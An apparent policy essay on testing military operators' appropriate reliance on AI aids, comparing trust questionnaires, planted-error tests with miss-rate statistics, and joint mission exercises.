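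A questionnaire is especially easy to influence. An operator who wants to stay on the team can tick higher numbers. A trainer whose course is judged by its pass rate can show students the machine's successes and skip its failures. Suppose a group's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the passing score is 5.0. About 31% will pass. If coaching adds one point to everyone's score, about 69% will pass, though nobody has become better at spotting the machine's errors. They may have become worse at it if the coaching raised their actual trust as well as their scores.

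Vendors can raise trust scores through design. Razin and Alexander point out that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust, and cite research suggesting that a system can gain trust by appearing transparent even when it is not. A vendor could therefore add a panel of plausible explanations and get better ratings from operators who understand the system no better than before. Military leaders may not resist this, because they often feel pressure for their programmes to succeed.

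Replacing the minimum with a band would not solve the problem, because if the passing range is 4.5 to 5.5, operators will soon learn to answer 5. Operators can also manipulate behavioural and bodily measures. An operator can raise her agreement rate by accepting every recommendation, and she can look at the machine less often if she knows a camera is tracking her gaze.

Goodhart's law does less harm when the only way to raise a score is to do the job better. Army crews train to score 70 in gunnery, but a crew that reaches that score by hitting more targets sooner has learned something useful. It may still neglect skills that the score sheet leaves out, such as questioning the machine. A readiness test should therefore measure as directly as possible what the team will have to do.

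### Planting errors

One direct test is to make the machine fail on purpose and see what the operator does. Testers take a set of cases with known answers, change some of the machine's outputs to realistic errors, and mix these with its normal outputs. The operator knows that errors are possible but not where they are. Testers then record the share of wrong outputs the operator accepts and the share of right outputs the operator rejects, which together describe appropriate reliance. They need both because an operator who rejected everything would catch every error.

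Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice. Unlike a trust questionnaire, a planted-error test checks whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, which the Department of Defense's manual requires testers to evaluate.

The main difficulty is the number of errors required. Suppose that an operator catches all 60 planted errors. Her true miss rate could still be about 5%, because someone who misses 5% of errors in the long run has a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, of catching 60 in a row. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is:

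1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of planted errors and she has missed none. A good approximation is 3/n.

| Planted errors, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single miss in 60 errors would raise the limit to nearly 8%. If six operators share the 60 errors and catch them all, the 5% limit applies to their average, and the evidence about each operator is only as strong as that in the first row.

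The satellite system produces four labels a minute, so an operator will see 60 errors in two and a half hours if 10% of the labels are wrong, but only after 25 hours if 1% are. Testers can save time by planting errors more often than they would really occur, but operators may notice that the machine has become unreliable and start checking more carefully. The test would then make them look more vigilant than they will be in service. One compromise is to spread the planted errors over weeks of ordinary training.

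The errors must also resemble those the machine will make in service. Razin and Alexander report that before the 2003 war the Army tested Patriot with a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features the tests had not included. Operators who had caught 60 errors from the test flights might still have missed the errors Patriot made in the war.

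A commander can translate a miss rate into consequences. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time and the operator misses 5% of its errors, about one label in 400 will be an undetected mistake, or one every 100 minutes at four labels a minute. That rate might be acceptable for routine surveillance and unacceptable for choosing strike targets. There is no comparable way to work out what a trust score of 5.3 implies for a mission.

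Goodhart's law applies here too, because trainers can teach operators to recognise the planted errors, particularly if testers reuse them. The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to evaluate an AI model with an independent dataset that its developers have not seen. Testers could likewise hide the planted errors from trainers and vendors and write new ones for each test.

### Testing the whole mission

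An operator can pass a planted-error test even if her team cannot complete its mission. She might check every label so carefully that she has no time left to direct the satellites. A joint mission test scores the people and the machine together in a realistic exercise. In Singh's simulation, the performance of combined human-AI systems did not fall between the cases expected to bound it, so separate tests of the person and the machine would not have predicted their joint performance.

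A mission test can also include the moments when control passes between the human and the machine. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense gives the example of a driverless vehicle that pulls over when it meets a construction crew and asks a remote operator to guide it through. Testers could check whether the operator understands the situation in time, and what the vehicle does if nobody answers. The department also wants testers to cover cases in which a person should intervene but does not.

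Exercises are expensive, so there are usually few of them, and a reliable machine may make no serious errors in any. A team that always accepts the machine's output could then score very well. A team might also score worse on a harder map even though the team itself hasn't changed. Testers can reduce the first problem by planting machine errors in the exercise, and the second by varying the conditions, if they can afford enough runs.

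The table compares the options.

| Use | What it tests most directly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score as a pass mark | What operators say about the machine | Predicts behaviour poorly and is easy to raise |
| Planted-error test | Whether operators catch errors and accept good output | Needs many realistic errors |
| Joint mission test | Whether the team can do the job | Few runs, perhaps with no serious machine error |
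| Trust score as a diagnostic | Possible reasons for a poor result | Needs other measures to rule out workload or lack of skill |

### Reasons to keep measuring trust

Planted errors and mission tests may be better evidence of readiness, but Razin and Alexander argue against dropping trust questionnaires. They acknowledge doubts about whether trust is measurable or useful to measure, but think that testers can measure it and that failing to do so can have serious consequences. They recommend combining validated questionnaires with behavioural measures. The Patriot shootdowns support their view that trust matters, but a questionnaire might not have prevented them, since high scores could have reassured the Army.

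The best argument for a trust score is that it can help explain a failure. Suppose two operators each miss 12 of 60 planted errors, and both seldom open the images behind the labels. The first rates her trust at 6.5 out of 7 and her workload as low, while the second rates his trust at 3.5 and his workload as very high. The first probably needs to see more of the machine's failures, and the second probably needs fewer tasks. Their miss rates and checking are the same, so those measures would not have revealed this difference. After the remedy, both should take a new planted-error test, because a change in their trust ratings would not show that they had started catching errors.

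Trust ratings may also explain why a team ignores a machine that works. The soldiers at Fort Carson mostly qualified in gunnery but distrusted their robotic vehicles, so their scores alone gave no reason for concern. An army that has paid for automation will want to know why crews avoid it. Razin and Alexander recommend questionnaires with several factors for this purpose, because such questionnaires can distinguish a crew that thinks the machine is incompetent from one that doubts whether it serves the crew's goals. Better software might help the first crew but not the second.

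A unit could also use trust ratings to monitor the same operators over time. A short questionnaire costs far less than a new round of planted errors, so the unit could give one after every software update and run the planted-error test if the answers shifted sharply. But in the experiment by Holland and colleagues, ratings stayed flat even as the aid got much worse, so the unit would still need to repeat the planted-error test after any update that could change the machine's errors.

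Operators are more likely to rate their trust honestly if the ratings do not affect their careers. A unit that uses the ratings only for diagnosis can keep individual answers from the officers who decide on certification and promotion. If operators also had to reach a pass mark, those officers would have to see the ratings, and operators would have a reason to give the answers that pass.
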